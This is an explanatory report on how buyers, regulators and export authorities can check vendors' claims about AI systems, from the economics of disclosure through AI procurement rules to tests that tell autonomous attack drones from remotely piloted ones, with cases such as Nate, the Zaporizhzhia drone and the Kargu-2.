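# Verifying Vendors' Claims of AI Capability in Procurement and Export Control

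## What a capability claim says, and who has to check it

Companies sell drones, software and AI models largely through claims about what they can do. A capability claim is a vendor's statement that a named system performs a task at a stated level under stated or implied conditions. Armed forces, public agencies and private firms rely on these claims when choosing what to buy. Governments also consider them, alongside technical data, when deciding which products need an export licence. Checking a claim can require engineering tests, statistics, document review or a legal inquiry. Claims about AI are harder to check because a trained model's behaviour depends on its data and surroundings in ways that a specification sheet rarely captures.

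A brochure for a small attack drone might read, "Finds and strikes vehicles autonomously, 90% hit rate, works under jamming." An engineer told to verify this claim would not know what to test, although most readers would feel they had learned roughly what the drone does.

### The parts of a claim

A capability claim can be tested only if it has six parts: the system version, the task, the conditions, the measure, the level, and what people do while the system works. The US military describes its own units' work in a similar way. Under the Joint Staff's *JMETL Development Handbook*, a command's list of essential tasks includes the conditions for those tasks and measurable standards. A claim about an AI product must also specify the version and the human role. The brochure includes only some of the six parts.

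| Part | What the vendor states | What a tester still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Nothing | Which airframe, camera, processor, software release and trained model? |
| Task | "Finds and strikes vehicles" | Which vehicles, parked or moving, in how large an area? Must the drone tell a tank from a bus? |
| Conditions | "Under jamming" | Which signals does the jammer block, and how strongly? What light, weather and terrain? |
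| Measure | "Hit rate" | Hits as a share of what? |
| Level | 90% | Over how many flights, and does the figure hold under jamming? |
| What people do | "Autonomously" | Who chooses the search area, who approves the target, and who can call off the strike? |

The most misleading omission is the denominator. Suppose the company launches 100 drones. Thirty crash or lose their way, 20 find no vehicle, and 50 dive at something, of which 45 hit what they dived at. The hit rate is 90% of attacks but 45% of launches, and the vendor can publish the 90% figure without lying. That figure may also include hits on objects that weren't vehicles, such as haystacks.

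The version matters because a trained model is a less stable product than a gun barrel. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, list ways in which buying AI differs from buying ordinary software. Performance depends on the training data and can decline as missions or surroundings change, and speed can vary widely with the processor. A 90% score that last spring's model earned on a laboratory computer is therefore weak evidence of how this autumn's model will perform on a cheap chip inside a drone.

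"Autonomously" is the vaguest word in the line. An autonomous system selects and carries out actions toward a goal without a person deciding them at the time. A remotely operated system is controlled by a person at a distance, and an onlooker who sees only the drone can easily mistake this for autonomy. Some drones fall between the two, with a pilot who flies to the area and picks out a truck, and software that steers the last few hundred metres. The brochure's wording loosely fits such a drone, but it also fits one that finds its own targets. The difference matters for the jamming claim. A drone that needs a pilot to choose the target fails if a jammer cuts the control link before the pilot has chosen, while a drone that finds its own targets may survive the loss of the link but still get lost without satellite navigation.

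A testable version of the line might read: "Release 4.2 hits a military truck in at least 90% of launches, in daylight over open farmland, with the control link and satellite navigation both jammed. The two-person crew that launches it marks a search area of one square kilometre and then takes no further part." A tester would still want to know the jammer's power and the truck's speed, but this claim could be proved false, while most of the original could not.

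### Who checks, and what the seller wants them to believe

Three kinds of checker may have to assess this brochure, each with a different question. A buyer asks whether the system will do the buyer's job, in the places where it will be used, well enough to justify the price. A market regulator, which polices what firms tell customers and investors, asks whether the company misled anyone. Part of that work now concerns AI washing, which is exaggerating what a product's AI does or falsely claiming that it uses AI.

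An export-control authority asks whether a product is capable enough, or military enough, to need a licence. Many of its cases concern dual-use items, which are products, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. The authority works from a control list, a government's list of items that need an export licence. The list describes most of them by their technical characteristics. Torres Trade Law's *EAR Enforcement Actions in 2021 BIS Enforcement Digest* says the American list sorts items by product type and technical parameters. Deciding which entry, if any, covers an item is called classification.

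The buyer, the regulator and the export authority can reach different conclusions about the same drone. If it hits its target 60% of the time under jamming, well below the advertised rate, the buyer has overpaid and the regulator may have a case. The export authority may still require a licence, because a drone that falls well short of its advertising can be a formidable weapon.

The seller also has reason to describe the drone differently to a buyer and to a licensing officer. Overstating its ability to the buyer can win a contract or a higher price. The seller may gain by understating it to the officer, because an item outside the stricter controls can reach more customers with less delay.

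The second motive is illustrated by a case that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs dual-use controls, brought against the American thermal-imaging company FLIR Systems. BIS alleged that in 2012 and 2013 FLIR gave inaccurate or incomplete information while seeking a ruling that its new heat-sensing chip came under the dual-use rules rather than the separate arms regulations. Officials worried that customers might use the chip for something other than smartphones. FLIR answered that it had designed the chip specifically for smartphones, although it had developed plans to sell it for military applications, according to European Sanctions' *BIS announces $300k settlement with FLIR Systems* (2021). The charge also covered statements about a mechanism to protect the chip against tampering. FLIR agreed to pay $307,922 to settle the allegations.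 The chip was not an AI product, but a maker of drone software would have the same incentive. FLIR's alleged fault lay in playing down the chip's purpose more than its performance, and one settlement can't show how common the behaviour is.

Vendors have reason to overstate a product's capability to buyers and understate it to licensing officers, so comparing the sales brochure with the licence application is an easy check. A licensing officer can read both, and a buyer can ask to see the application. If the brochure promises that the product can hunt for targets under jamming and the application describes hobby-grade guidance, at least one document is inaccurate, unless they describe different versions.

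### Why the market does not reveal quality by itself

Without checks, the market may not price good drones above bad ones or keep bad ones from selling when sellers know more than buyers. Akerlof (1970) explained why in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

In his model, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. If that price is 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56.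 At any price p, the average car on offer has quality p/2 and is worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

The market collapses completely in Akerlof's example because of the numbers he chose. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners do, trade would continue. An army at war may well value drones that highly, and it would keep buying good and bad ones alike at a price that reflects their average quality. The maker of the better drone would still earn nothing extra for what it spent on improving it. Akerlof argues more broadly that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated customers lose and the honest business it drives out.

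### When silence counts as bad news

A decade later two economists reached nearly the opposite conclusion, and MIT lecture notes call the two principles "roughly inverses". Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may stay silent but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that an unlabelled box is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that the seller's words allow, a seller who knows this does best by telling the whole truth.

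With several sellers, the argument applies to each in turn, starting with the best. For example, three drone makers might sell products that hit their targets 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. If none of them publishes its figure, buyers pay each one the price of a 70% drone, the average of the three. The best maker gains by publishing its figure. The average for the other two is then 60%, so the middle maker gains by publishing too. Buyers can then infer that the last maker has the 50% drone. Economists call this process unraveling.

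Its strict rule for reading a brochure is to interpret anything left unspecified in the way least favorable to the product. "Up to 90%" then guarantees nothing, because zero would also satisfy it. A hit rate without a denominator is read as a share of attacks rather than launches, and "under jamming" is read as jamming by the weakest device that counts as a jammer.

The rule protects a buyer only under certain conditions, mainly that someone can check what the seller discloses. Grossman assumes that an outside party can verify the statement after the sale at negligible cost, as with the weight of a diamond. He contrasts this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" is undefined. The brochure's "autonomously" can't be verified for the same reason. Even the 90% figure is expensive to check, because telling it from 70% takes many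 flights and each hit uses up a drone.

Where quality itself is too costly to verify, Grossman suggests, the seller can instead give a warranty against an event that is easy to see, such as a car breaking down. A drone maker could likewise refund the price of every drone that misses. His model, however, assumes that the chance of the event depends only on the product's quality. Whether a drone hits a truck also depends on the crew and on the enemy's jammers, and the maker will blame misses on both.

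*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) adds a second condition. It models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Full disclosure again follows, provided that the buyer can also verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." Such a statement is hard to verify. A company that flew forty tests and shows three videos may be truthful about all three, but the buyer has no way to know how many other tests there were. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of results. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

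*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of this research, lists further assumptions behind unraveling. Quality must vary along a single scale, disclosure must cost nothing, sellers must know their own product's quality completely, and buyers must draw the right conclusion from silence. The third assumption can easily fail for a drone maker, which may never have tested its drone against a serious jammer and may prefer not to. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that where learning about quality is costly, a duty to disclose can lead sellers to learn less. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results.

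The assumption about buyers looks weak too. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment that ran the disclosure game, in which one player held private information and another had to act on what the first revealed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Professional procurement officers may do better. But a ministry that buys a drone system once a decade gets little such feedback, and AI vendors do leave results out of their published documents.

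### The vocabulary of checking

If disclosure works only when someone can check it, the type of check matters. An independent tester tests a product and has no stake in the result, apart from any fee for the test. An early example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety tester, which Dranove and Jin trace to a bureau that insurers set up in 1894 to test electrical fittings for a fee.

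The usual test for an AI model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Its value depends on whether the answers were in the model's training data. Testers therefore want held-out test data, which the vendor has not seen and so could not have trained on. For the drone, that could be footage of vehicles and landscapes that the company never had.

Armed forces divide their tests by purpose. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check that a system meets its technical specification. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions to see whether it does its job. A developmental test of the drone might measure whether its camera software keeps tracking a truck at 800 metres while a jammer of known power runs nearby. In an operational test, ordinary soldiers would launch it from a muddy field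 at vehicles whose crews were trying to hide. The 90% could be accurate in the developmental test but far off in the operational one, so a buyer who hears that the drone "passed military testing" has to ask which kind.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that the US Air Force has traditionally treated developmental and operational testing as separate phases. A system that fails its developmental tests goes back to the engineers, one that passes moves on to operational testing, and one that passes both goes to the field. The report concludes that this division has worked well for most of the service's weapons over 70 years but fails for AI. Deployed models are certain to meet conditions that their training data did not cover, so developers have to keep retraining them, and each retrained model needs testing again.

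## What vendors disclose on paper

The cheapest way to check a capability claim is to send the vendor questions and read the answers. A buyer can do this before signing anything, without a test range or engineers. Some developers answer the usual questions in advance in a model card, a short document covering an AI model's intended uses, training and test results. In 2019 researchers at IBM proposed a similar "factsheet" for AI services, which they described as a supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer vouches for its own product.

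The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments that began in 2023 and has grown to more than 600 public bodies, publishes an AI FactSheet for vendors to complete. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as the product's purpose, its training data, how the vendor measures performance and how well the product currently performs. In practice, a vendor has to complete the form to join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that the form is complete, and each government judges the quality of the answers itself.

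### What 39 completed forms contained

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied the 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored each sheet separately and then settled their disagreements. They used a three-point rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, and applied it to four topics: intended use, governance, training data, and testing. For performance, the levels look like this:

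| Score | What the answer contains | Example from the sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No information about testing, or reassurance without specifics | An office chatbot with "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" |
| 2 | Some information, such as a result without the method | An office chatbot with precision of 79.5%, against a target of 90% |
| 3 | Method, results, who did the testing, and when the vendor retests | None |

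Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on that topic. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One company that sells software for spotting objects in city streets wrote only that it had gathered its data with "proprietary methods".

Twenty-one of the 39 sheets reported no performance results. (Elsewhere the paper gives 22 sheets the lowest score for testing.) Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number. The measure was often just "accuracy" or "usefulness", though a few vendors named a technical one, such as word error rate for speech transcription. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, and most vendors described their test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". A city therefore couldn't rerun a vendor's test, or tell whether one product's 90% was better than another's 80%.

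Several vendors answered the performance question with business results instead. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A police department or planning office may want that reduction, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and staff can also save time by filing reports with more mistakes.

The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, and the researchers did not test any of the products. A detailed but entirely false answer could have earned a 3. The sample is also small, and it probably overstates how much vendors disclose in general, since these vendors had chosen to take part in a coalition that promotes disclosure.

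### Why vendors leave the numbers out

Many vendors treated the FactSheet as an advertisement. The coalition puts completed sheets in a public registry that works as a searchable marketplace, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a customer reads about a product. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that the aim was to "maximize the eyeballs". Vendors with that aim have little reason to mention the cases in which their product fails.

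The same publicity made vendors cautious. Public-records laws can require a government to release what a company has sent it, and one vendor complained that an answer "could get right into your competitor's hands". Small firms without much legal staff worried most. Another vendor would not describe its methods, saying "that's our edge".

Other vendors could not answer. Many companies that sell AI to cities build on another developer's large model and don't know what data that developer trained it on.

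Trade secrecy and ignorance of how another company trained the underlying model explain some gaps in disclosure, but they are weaker explanations for a missing performance figure. A vendor can publish an error rate without revealing its prompts or fine-tuning, and the figure would give a competitor little help in copying the product. It can also test its own product on a few hundred questions without knowing how the underlying model was trained. A vendor that leaves the performance answer blank more likely has no figure or has a poor one.

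Unraveling would expose these vendors only if buyers treated missing information as a bad sign, and some interviewees had other priorities. A finance specialist in a small city did not want to "get technical" and cared only about how a product solves the problem. That is reasonable, but a chatbot that gets permit rules wrong one time in five does not solve the problem. Agencies that did want technical detail often lacked staff who could interpret it. Many relied instead on security and general management certificates, which give little information about how often a model is right.

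Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the form works as the start of a conversation between a city and a vendor. When a vendor wrote that performance in poor conditions would "totally depend on the use case", a city could reply by describing its own use and asking again. Another said it managed bias through mandatory human review, and a city could ask who the reviewers are and what they look at. A privacy specialist in a large city recalled a vendor that answered as well as it could because it "felt safe" and did not expect a trap. The paper advises the coalition not to certify products on FactSheet answers alone, and cities to add pilots, system tests and outside audits.

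The evidence for this second argument is weaker because it rests on what people said about their own dealings, and the study did not follow purchases to see whether the conversations produced better numbers. Also, if vendors hold back because written answers may become public, they will probably be most candid in meetings, and a buyer will struggle to hold a company to statements that nobody wrote down.

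### What US federal rules require

The US government has far more bargaining power than a city, but its rules emphasize documents and access more than performance figures. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set the general policy in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-22, which directed agencies to put certain terms in AI contracts, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). A second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, told agencies to obtain a model card or similar document, which can include benchmark scores, from anyone selling them a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. Neither memorandum sets up a body to check those scores, so the agency buying the model has to check them.

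The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, then wrote a standard clause. It took effect on 19 October 2026 as an interim policy, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents and other products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It would not cover a drone that recognises trucks with an ordinary vision model.

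The clause requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to build and configure a model that prioritises accuracy, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, so a contractor whose chatbot is often wrong could still comply if it had made a reasonable attempt to improve it.

The clause is stronger on checking. Will reports that the government may run its own automated assessments of a model's truthfulness, safety, bias and anything else it chooses to examine, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The agency can run its benchmarks on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools for this. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends the clause's structure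 to private buyers, points out that a demonstration on another copy of the model would not show how the purchased service behaves.

An agency that never uses its right to test a vendor's system will know only what the vendor has told it. To test the system, the agency needs its own questions and a method for marking the answers. Few of the local governments in the FactSheet study would have had either.

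Contractors must also tell the government within seven calendar days when they identify a material change that degrades the model's performance or truthfulness, or weakens its safeguards. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and the harm the contractor found. Because the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the problem, a contractor that rarely tests its model may have little to report.

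Before replacing or retiring a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the model, as was common among the FactSheet vendors, the contractor must pass on that company's retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

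Industry lobbied hard over successive drafts of GSA's proposed AI contract clause. The June 2026 version exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Vendors had raised a similar trade-secret concern about the FactSheet.

Military buyers follow separate, more scattered rules. Lugo and Davis traced a hypothetical AI purchase through the Pentagon's software-buying process and found that the core guidance gives weak or no direction on training data, on tracking which model is in use, or on when falling performance should trigger retraining. Supplementary documents cover some of this, but each program office must work out how they apply. An officer buying the drone in the brochure would have to write many of the questions from scratch.

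### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring vendors to state a performance figure. It imposes strict duties on vendors of "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Under Article 15, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. The instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy. The vendor must also keep technical documentation, including dated and signed test reports.

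The vendor largely chooses the metric. A company selling software to rank job applicants could report how often the software agrees with its own recruiters, but that would not show whether the recruiters chose well. New York City's law on hiring software is narrower, but it prescribes how an auditor must test for bias, using measures such as the impact ratio, which is the software's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the most-selected group.

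For most of the listed high-risk uses, the vendor also assesses its own compliance. Some biometric systems need approval from an outside body, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing approval process, which often involves an outside body too. National authorities can demand the documents and test records of any high-risk system. But the Act does not require anyone outside the company to rerun an accuracy test before a typical hiring tool goes on sale.

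The accuracy duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, after the EU's amendments postponed it from 2 August 2026. Even then, it will not help buyers of attack drones, because the Act exempts systems made exclusively for military purposes. Kuehnert and colleagues leave open whether compulsory disclosure will produce fuller or more guarded answers than voluntary forms do.

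### Turning a vague answer into a testable one

One FactSheet listed a product's performance as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If the product were a chatbot that answers residents' questions for a city, this would give a score and a rough measure but omit the version tested, the questions asked, who marked the responses, whether a refusal counted as an error, and whether staff corrected any responses first.

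The mix of questions alone could make the figure useless. For example, the vendor might have tested the chatbot on 800 questions about opening hours and paying bills and 200 about building permits. If the chatbot got 96% of the first group right and 66% of the second, it would score 90% overall. In a city where half the questions concern permits, the same chatbot would be right only 81% of the time, and most of its mistakes would affect people about to spend money on construction.

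An honest vendor could instead have written: "In March we tested release 3.1 on 1,000 questions, drawn at random from those sent last year by residents of two client cities. We had kept all of them out of its training data. Two city employees marked each response against the published rules. No staff edited the responses beforehand, and we counted refusals as errors. Release 3.1 correctly answered 96% of the 800 questions on hours and bills, and 66% of the 200 on permits. We repeat the test for every release." This statement would probably have earned a 3, which no vendor got, and it reveals no trade secrets.

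The disclosure is still the vendor's account of its own test. The city could ask the vendor to promise a result on a future test in the contract: "Release 3.1 will correctly answer at least 90% of 300 permit questions that the city draws at random from its own inbox and does not show the vendor beforehand. Two permit officers will mark the responses, and a refusal counts as an error." The city can run that test in about a week with its own staff. A vendor whose records show 66% on permit questions would be unwise to sign, and the city would learn a good deal from its reluctance.

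## Telling autonomy from remote control

A city can test a chatbot with its own questions, but a drone buyer is more likely to watch the maker's product hit a truck in a field. This demonstrates that the drone can fly and hit something, but not who or what decided where it went, because three different systems could produce the same flight. A pilot could be steering from out of sight. The drone could be following a route that an engineer entered beforehand, ending where the truck was parked. Or software on board could have found the truck and selected it as the target.

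Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, warned that observers cannot readily tell "by appearance alone" whether a drone is autonomous or remotely controlled. For example, in 2025 the US Air Force was considering jet drones from Anduril and General Atomics to fly alongside its crewed fighters. General Atomics used a remote pilot for its drone's first flight, as it does with every new aircraft, to gather better data and reduce risk, according to Losey (2025), in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*. Anduril planned a first flight with "no stick and throttle", which it called semiautonomous. Someone would press a button, and onboard software would fly a planned profile while people on the ground watched. A spectator could not have told the two methods apart, and neither required the aircraft to choose a destination.

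### Four functions under one word

For an armed drone, "autonomous" can describe at least four functions: navigation, detection, target choice and weapon release. Software or a person can perform each one, and readers often assume that a claim about one function covers the rest.

| Function | A claim that may be true | What a reader may wrongly add |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | "Flies its mission autonomously" | It can find a target when it arrives |
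| Detection | "AI recognises military vehicles" | It acts on what it recognises, when it may only draw a box on the pilot's screen |
| Target choice | "Selects its own target" | It works out for itself what is worth attacking, when people may have ranked the target types in advance |
| Release | "Strikes autonomously" | It also chose the target, when a pilot may have done so |

In a test by the drone-software company Auterion on 13 January 2026, one operator in Florida sent three "autonomous strike drones" against three targets (Prus, *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*). The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of lethal force. The software navigated, held formation, kept the drones from colliding and guided them to impact, according to Defense and Munitions. The word "autonomous" therefore fairly describes the flying, but not the decision to use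 lethal force.

The meaning of "autonomous" can even change within one announcement. Defence Industry Europe's *Fortem conducts autonomous counter-drone swarm test using AI-powered SkyDome system* describes a test in which five interceptors stopped five incoming drones. The incoming drones followed instructions set in advance, on what the article calls "pre-programmed autonomous attack missions". Fortem's software had to respond to them, and it planned the interceptions without human involvement.

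Military writers often grade autonomy by the human's role. A person "in the loop" must approve each strike, a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it, and a person "out of the loop" can neither approve nor stop it. These grades make sense only when applied to one function at a time. The Florida operator was in the loop for the strikes, but software handled the formation flying.

Governments also define autonomy differently. A US directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Kania contrasts this with a definition that Chinese diplomats offered in 2018, under which a weapon is autonomous only if nobody can stop it after launch. A drone that picks its own targets but has a working abort button is autonomous under the American definition but not the Chinese one.

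Choosing a target doesn't require sophisticated AI. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions nobody knew at launch. This is much easier than telling a military truck from a farm truck.

### Cutting the link and moving the truck

The most direct test for a hidden pilot is to cut the data link. The tester should do this, by jamming or removing the radio, because a vendor may switch off one channel and leave another running. Mobile-phone and satellite connections count as links, and so does the thin fibre-optic cable that some attack drones unspool behind them, which radio jamming doesn't affect. If the pilot selects a target before the tester cuts the link, a hit afterwards shows only that the drone can follow a target already chosen for it.

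A drone that continues its mission after its control link is cut early in the flight is flying without a remote pilot, but it may still be following a stored route. If it turns for home instead, it may be following a safety rule for lost connections, so the tester needs to know about that rule before counting the flight as a failure.

To rule out a stored route, the tester can change the scene without warning. If the field has five parking places and the tester parks a truck in one at random after the vendor has finished programming the drone, a drone flying to a fixed point will find the truck by luck one time in five. The tester should also supply the truck, in case the vendor's has a hidden radio beacon, and add a bus or a decoy if the vendor claims that the drone can tell these from a truck.

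Changing the scene does not expose a hidden pilot, who can see that the truck has moved. A tester therefore has to combine the two checks by moving the truck and cutting the link before anyone could have told the drone the truck's new position. If the drone still attacks the truck and leaves the bus alone, neither a pilot nor a stored route explains the result, though on a single flight it could still be luck.

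If the tester can't cut the link, response delay offers weaker evidence. People need roughly a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and longer to choose between options. Sending video to a pilot and commands back adds more delay. A tester could drop a screen that hides the truck and film the drone with a high-speed camera. If the drone starts turning towards the truck within a twentieth of a second, no person decided on that turn after seeing the truck. A slow turn proves little, because software can be slow too. Even a fast turn rules out a person only for that turn, since someone may have told the drone earlier to attack whatever appeared behind the screen.

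### What the computer and the logs can prove

Opening the drone can settle questions that watching it can't. If it has no processor able to analyse images and no link to a computer elsewhere, it can't recognise trucks. If it has no receiver of any kind, nobody can steer it after launch.

Ukrainian investigators used this approach after a small winged Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drone hit a wall while heading for a petrol station. From this wreck and others, the investigators concluded that Russia was letting AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition models, and that its object-recognition code was unencrypted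 and still readable. They found no antenna. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that the software had learned to identify propane tanks.

The Nvidia chip seems to be the weakest of the three finds, since the same computer could help a pilot by highlighting objects on a screen, although Staples quotes an analyst who called it "the best proof" that Russia is testing autonomous targeting. The missing antenna is stronger evidence, but an explosion can destroy an antenna, so investigators would also want to check the circuit boards for a radio receiver. The code is the best evidence of what the drone was looking for.

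These finds make a remote pilot unlikely. They don't quite rule out a drone that flew to the petrol station's stored coordinates and never used its recognition software to steer. Investigators could check by running the recovered code on an identical computer and showing it footage in which the tanks appear in different places. If the steering commands follow the tanks, the software was selecting where to strike. Even then, people had chosen the petrol station, and the software selected only what to hit there. Because Ukraine is a party to the war, outside experts should be able to repeat the test.

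If a drone survives its flight, a tester can read its logs. Useful logs record what the software detected, how it ranked each object, and whether each command came from the radio or the onboard computer. Since the vendor's software usually writes these files, the tester should copy them before the vendor handles the drone and compare them with an independent recording of the radio traffic. If the drone received a burst of signals just before it turned, the vendor would need to explain them, because an operator may have commanded the turn.

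### Counting the people behind a service

A buyer of an online service has no hardware to inspect, and any hidden operators may be on another continent. The company Nate promised that its shopping app would complete purchases on any retail website after a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app could "transact online without human intervention", apart from "edge cases" in which the AI failed.

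Prosecutors charged Saniger with fraud in April 2025. They allege that Nate's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand, according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). They also say that Nate added simple bots in late 2021, although Saniger had told investors that it didn't use them. If the allegations are true, Nate was selling a system that supposedly decided for itself, but it used hidden workers, the equivalent of a remote pilot, and simple bots, the equivalent of a pre-programmed route.

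An investor could have checked the claim against the payroll. Saniger pitched a product capable of 10,000 transactions a day, according to CBS News. Suppose a person needs three minutes to make a purchase. If the AI failed on 5% of the orders, staff would have 500 purchases to complete each day. That is 25 hours of work, or three to four people on eight-hour shifts. Doing all 10,000 by hand would take 500 hours, or about 63 people. A company with hundreds of "purchasing assistants" has far more staff than a few edge cases require. Some might handle refunds or complaints, so the investor would also need to see what work they did.

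The indictment alleges that Nate set up a new call centre when a tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021. A storm there shouldn't much affect an app that runs on software, unless its servers are there too, so the move was another clue that the app relied on people. An investor could check for this reliance by placing several hundred orders at once at three in the morning. A call centre would build up a queue, while software with enough computing power would handle the orders together.

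In a still better test, the investor could build a small retail site, buy from it through the app, and check the site's records for where each visitor connected from and how quickly it filled in the form. Fast, regular entries could still come from a bot, so the investor would rearrange the checkout page between orders. A simple bot would probably fail on the new page, and a person would need extra time to read it.

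The most direct evidence was Nate's internal dashboard, which displayed its automation rate. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a "trade secret", which is a weak reason to withhold an automation rate, as it is for an error rate. He raised about $42 million, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on "AI washing"* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that the charges came three years after the news site The Information reported that people were doing the work. To establish now how much of the work was automated, a court would need the dashboard's history, the purchase logs and the contractors' time sheets from the same weeks.

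### The Swedish drone inside a human-drawn map

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snowy test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and dropped an explosive charge on it. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) brought the test to wide attention in September and pointed out that the drone had relied on a map that people had drawn. "NATO-backed" seems to refer to the software's developer, the Swedish company Scaleout. NATO's start-up programme DIANA selected Scaleout in 2025, according to the Swedish defence-industry association SOFF. The phrase doesn't mean that NATO tested the drone.

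People set the mission's limits and pressed the start button. A pilot stood by but never intervened, and the data link stayed up throughout, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026). If that account is right, software performed all four functions within those limits. Scaleout's engineers describe a system that runs entirely on board, on a smaller computer from the same Nvidia family as the one investigators found in Zaporizhzhia.

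The company advertises more than the test showed. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* promises "full autonomy" without continuous radio links, but the drone had a continuous link during the demonstration. Nothing suggests that anyone used the link to help the drone, but an outsider has only the participants' word for that. A buyer who expects jamming needs to see the drone work with the link cut.

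BAE Systems Bofors, the arms maker that hosted the event, did not mention the strike in its press release. This does not necessarily mean that something went wrong. A buyer can infer bad news from silence only when the seller would gain by speaking, and an arms maker may not want publicity for a drone that picks its own targets. The release also had to cover about 20 companies and three days of events.

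A recording of the January radio traffic would show whether anyone sent the drone a command after launch. To test the advertised version, Scaleout would have to repeat the flight with the radio removed and the engineering vehicle placed where an outside tester chose after the programming was finished. The tester should also ask who ranked the target types. If people ranked engineering vehicles above trucks, the drone only had to recognise the vehicle and apply the ranking, which is a narrower skill than judging military value.

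### Three accounts of the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone that can wait in the air before diving on a target. In a United Nations (2021) report, experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya wrote that retreating fighters pursued by government-aligned forces in 2020 were "remotely engaged" by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". They added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

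The wording does not establish that a machine hunted people on its own, although many readers took it as the first recorded case. The "or" leaves unclear which weapon struck whom, and the sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do without tying it to a particular attack. The panel gave no date, place or victim for an autonomous strike, and the annex on the Kargu-2 contains only an infographic. The panel cited confidential military sources, UN reporting, think-tank work, its own analysis and social media commentary for its wider account of the fighting.

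The panel was far more exact when its task required it. The same report lists 101 suspicious cargo flights by one airline, many with aircraft numbers and call signs. The panel's job was to find breaches of the embargo. Delivering a Kargu-2 to Libya would be a breach whether a person or software chose the targets, so the panel had little reason to investigate which did.

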